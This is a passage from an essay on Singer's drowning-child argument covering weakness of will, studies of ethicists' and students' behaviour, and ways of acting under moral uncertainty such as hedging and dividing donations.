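Leaving aside whether an anti-realist has to resolve such conflicts at all, Anna has to explain how the pond differs from the shop and accept what her explanation implies in other cases. If she thinks distance matters, she can imagine a button that would save a child ten thousand miles away but ruin the suit she is wearing. If she would have to press it, distance is not the difference. If she thinks it matters that drowning children are rare, she can imagine passing one every morning. She might not have to save all of them, but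 it would be odd if she could therefore ignore the first.

Anna could say that there must be some difference even though she can't find it. If so, she should ask why claim 2 seems so obvious to her. Singer draws on the philosopher J. O. Urmson's suggestion that duties exist to forbid behaviour that would make life in a society intolerable. A society needs rules against killing and stealing but can survive without a rule about helping outsiders. This could explain why people feel no guilt about buying clothes during a famine, whether or not they should. Anna also gains a suit if claim 2 is true, which is another reason for her to distrust it.

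Ben's failure is an example of akrasia, or acting against one's own judgement of what one ought to do. In Plato's *Protagoras*, Socrates argues that nobody who knows what is best does something else. In the twentieth century, R. M. Hare held that someone who sincerely accepts that he ought to do something will do it if he is physically and psychologically able. On either view, Ben doesn't really accept Singer's conclusion, or he can't help buying the suit. Donald Davidson argued in "How Is Weakness of the Will Possible?" (1970) that people can act as Ben does, but that they are irrational because they act on a reason they judge to be weaker.

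Ben needs to give some evidence that his judgement is sincere, since claiming to be weak is easier than giving money away. Regret would be some evidence, but it would be better evidence if he committed himself when he wasn't tempted, for example by signing a form that sends part of his salary to charity each month. If he refuses to sign even when he isn't tempted by a suit, he is probably more like Anna or Carol than he admits. Signing would be like the future-biased patient asking her doctor not to offer her the second pill.

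Failing to act on one's judgement can also turn out well. In Mark Twain's novel, Huckleberry Finn believes he ought to turn in Jim, who has escaped from slavery, but can't bring himself to do it. The philosopher Nomy Arpaly argues that Huck is responding to good reasons that he doesn't recognise as reasons. Ben's reluctance is harder to defend in this way, because it comes from caring about a suit, while Huck's came from concern for Jim. Singer says that few people will do everything they ought to do, and that it would be dishonest to treat this as evidence that they ought not to do it.

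Sobel describes Carol's position near the end of his paper. Perhaps morality requires Joe to give up his kidney, but if the sacrifice is large enough, he does not have most reason to do it. Wolf's position is also closer to Carol's than to Anna's. She concluded that being as morally good as possible is not always the best way to live, not that moral theories should require less.

Carol has to explain when other considerations outweigh morality. She presumably thinks she should not let the child in the pond drown to save her suit, or steal a suit from the shop. If her desire for a suit outweighs her duty to save a distant child, she has to explain why it doesn't outweigh those duties too. If she can't, she faces Singer's three claims again, with "wrong" replaced by "not what I have most reason to do".

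She has an answer that Anna lacks. If her reasons depend on what she cares about, as Sobel believes, then caring more about one child gives her a stronger reason to save that child, even if how much she cares makes no moral difference. She may care intensely about the child she can see and only mildly about the one she can't. But then a man who cares about neither child may have no strong reason to save either, although it would be wrong of him not to. Williams accepted something like this about Owen Wingrave, and Parfit would have thought it absurd.

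### What professors of ethics do

An observer in the shop could not tell Anna, Ben and Carol apart. But if understanding a moral argument usually changed what people did, we might expect professors of ethics, who study such arguments for a living, to behave differently from their colleagues. Schwitzgebel and Rust (2014) review their tests of this in *The Behavior of Ethicists*. In one, they surveyed 198 ethicists, 208 other philosophers and 167 professors in other subjects about their moral views and then about their behaviour.

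| | Ethicists | Other philosophers | Other professors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thought regularly eating mammals was morally bad | 60% | 45% | 19% |
| Had eaten a mammal at their last evening meal | 37% | 33% | 45% |
| Thought a typical professor need not give to charity | 9% | 24% | 25% |
| Reported giving at least 3% of their income | 66% | 42% | 63% |
| Correlation between how much they thought people should give and how much they gave | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.62 |

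The ethicists had stricter views about meat and charity than the other two groups, but did not clearly behave better. They reported giving more than other philosophers, but about as much as professors in other subjects. As one direct measure, the researchers promised half of the professors a $10 donation to charity for returning the survey. The promise made no difference among the ethicists, 59% of whom replied with or without it, but it raised the response rate among other philosophers from 59% to 67%.

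Although 60% of the ethicists thought it morally bad to eat mammals regularly, only 27% said that they ate none in a typical week. So about a third or more of the ethicists ate mammals at least once a week despite thinking it bad to eat them regularly. Some of them may have been weak, like Ben, and others may have agreed with Carol. The survey covered what the professors thought was morally bad, not what they thought they should do all things considered, so its results cannot distinguish these explanations.

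Schwitzgebel and Rust also looked at behaviour such as answering students' emails, voting, and leaving rubbish behind at conferences. When they combined 17 measures, ethicists broke the relevant norm in 20.8% of cases and other philosophers in 21.1%. All of this research comes from one group. It compares people who chose different careers, so it can't show how the ethicists would have behaved if they had never studied ethics.

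### What people do after hearing an argument

Experiments can answer that question better. *Do ethics classes influence student behavior?* (Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer, 2020) tested whether students buy less meat after a class on the ethics of eating it. Singer and Cokelet expected that they would, while Schwitzgebel expected no detectable effect.

The researchers divided 1,332 students in four large philosophy courses into two groups. One group read an article by James Rachels arguing that it is wrong to eat meat, discussed it for 50 minutes, and could watch a short film about farming. The other group did the same with an article by Singer on giving to charity. The researchers then obtained campus restaurant receipts for 495 of the students, who did not know that anyone was studying their purchases. They focused on purchases of at least $4.99, to leave out most snacks and drinks.

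Before the class, 52% of these purchases contained meat in both groups. Afterwards, the figure fell to 45% among students who had studied meat and stayed at 52% among the others. The first group therefore bought meat about one-eighth less often than before. The reduction seemed to last for at least several weeks. In an anonymous questionnaire, 43% of this group agreed that it is unethical to eat meat from factory farms, compared with 29% of the other group.

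Agreement that factory-farmed meat is unethical was only weakly related to how much meat the students bought (a correlation of −0.13), so a change of belief does not fully explain why they bought less. Most of the reduction came from many students eating slightly less meat, and the researchers found only one who appeared to have become a vegetarian. All the instructors who taught the sessions on meat were vegetarians, so some students may have followed their example rather than the argument. The researchers also gave students vouchers for one campus restaurant. In each group, only 10% of the vouchers used were spent on meals without meat, but too few students used them for a modest effect to be detectable.

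In *Students Eat Less Meat After Studying Meat Ethics*, Schwitzgebel, Cokelet and Singer report a further study of 730 students, all of whom read Rachels. Meat fell from 51% to 42% of purchases of at least $4.99. They also cite a similar result by Jalil and colleagues, but note that all three studies took place at universities in southern California. A brief appeal may achieve less than a class. *Changing Hearts and Plates* reports a trial in which researchers gave students either a pamphlet about farm animals or an unrelated one, then tracked over 200,000 food purchases. The pamphlet about farm animals had no significant lasting effect overall.

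But students in the 2020 experiment who had read Singer on charity were less likely than the others to say that they planned to avoid spending large sums on luxuries. They may have resented the criticism, or realised how many of their purchases Singer would count as luxuries. Some philosophers had worried that people will ignore morality altogether if it is too demanding. Singer had replied that this was an empirical matter, and that in any case it affects only what we should demand of others, not what we ourselves ought to do.

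The students' answers do not show how much they donated, and experiments with real donations have been more favorable to Singer. In "Comparing the Effect of Rational and Emotional Appeals on Donation Behavior" (2020), Matthew Lindauer, Singer and colleagues found that a version of the pond argument increased donations about as much as a photograph of a single child in need did. Schwitzgebel and the psychologist Fiery Cushman held a contest for the most effective argument for giving. To test the entries, they had participants decide how much of a $10 bonus they would donate if they won it. Those who read the winning entry, by Singer and Lindauer, offered about $4 on average, compared with about $2.60 for those who read an unrelated text.

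These are small gifts out of unexpected money, far from what Singer asks for. Together with the studies of meat, they suggest that arguments can change what people do, but usually only modestly. Many of the students behaved as if they had given an argument some weight without accepting its conclusion. Philosophers who study moral uncertainty (uncertainty about which moral view is correct) have tried to work out how someone could do this on purpose.

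### Hedging between Singer and the ordinary view

Suppose Anna still thinks Singer is probably wrong, but gives his view a probability of $p$. If he is right, keeping the money is 20 units worse than giving it away. If the ordinary view is right, giving it away is 1 unit worse, because she goes without a suit for no sufficient reason. William MacAskill, Krister Bykvist and Toby Ord recommend in *Moral Uncertainty* (2020) that, where such amounts are comparable, she treat them like the values in any other gamble. She should then give the money away if

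$$20p > 1 \times (1-p), \quad\text{that is, if}\quad p > \frac{1}{21} \approx 4.8\%.$$

She should therefore give the money away even if she is 90% sure that Singer is wrong. This doesn't mean that she should give away everything, because as she gives more, she has to give up things more important than a suit. If she would lose $c$ units on the ordinary view by making another gift, and the gift would still prevent a loss of 20 units on Singer's, she should make it only if $c$ is less than $20p/(1-p)$, where $p$ is her confidence in Singer's view. She should stop when $c$ reaches about 2.2 if $p$ is 10%, or 20 if $p$ is 50%.

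An argument as unusual as Singer's may still deserve Anna's 5%, because past moral reformers have been right often enough that a conclusion's unpopularity is not a good reason to give it almost no chance. In the conversation with Greenberg, John points out that early utilitarians such as Jeremy Bentham opposed slavery and supported votes for women long before most people did. He takes this as evidence for their theory, much as successful predictions support a scientific one. The evidence is limited, since a fair test would also count their mistakes, and John mentions that Bentham and John Stuart Mill disagreed about colonisation.

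The 20 and the 1 are harder to justify. Singer's view and the ordinary view do not share a unit, so the result depends on how Anna converts one into the other. If she divides every value on Singer's view by 40, keeping the money is only half a unit worse if he is right, and she should give only if she is more than 67% confident that he is. Some philosophers propose scaling the views so that their judgements vary by the same amount across a set of options. If the only options are buying the suit and giving the money away, this makes the stakes equal on both views, and she should follow whichever she thinks more likely. But hedging was attractive because a life seems to matter far more than a suit, and this scaling removes that difference. A larger set of options might preserve it, but then she has to justify her choice of options.

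Anna also shares Pascal's problem, because a view with high enough stakes can determine her decision even if she hardly believes it. Not all such views would favour giving, and on one of them, spending money on strangers might be a terrible betrayal of her own children. Her decision could then depend on a slight difference in plausibility between two views she considers nearly absurd.

### Dividing the money

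Anna can avoid both problems by dividing her resources among the moral views she takes seriously, in proportion to her confidence in each. If she has $10,000 left after paying for necessities and thinks Singer's view has a 10% chance of being right, she sets aside $1,000 to spend as he would recommend and uses the rest as she likes. She doesn't have to compare units, and no view gets more than its share, however high the stakes are according to that view. Harry Lloyd has developed a version of this approach that also allows trades between views. For example, Anna could follow Singer's view when choosing a charity for money she was already going to donate, in return for following the ordinary view on a choice that is more important by that view's standards.

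But the division ignores the stakes even when they are obvious. If Anna gives Singer's view a 4% chance of being right, it gets 4% of the money whether that would save a life or prevent a headache. The method is also hard to apply to choices that can't be divided, such as whether Joe should donate a kidney. And it assumes that the money is Anna's to divide. Singer quotes Thomas Aquinas, who wrote that whatever someone has beyond his needs belongs by natural right to the poor. Anyone who agrees with Aquinas will think that the $9,000 Anna kept belongs to the poor.

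Dividing money is still better than ignoring an argument because she can't accept all of it. It may work for Ben too, although he already believes Singer. In January, he could arrange for a fixed share of his salary to go to charity each month. That is less than he thinks he ought to give, but he would no longer have to resist buying a new suit every time he passed the shop.
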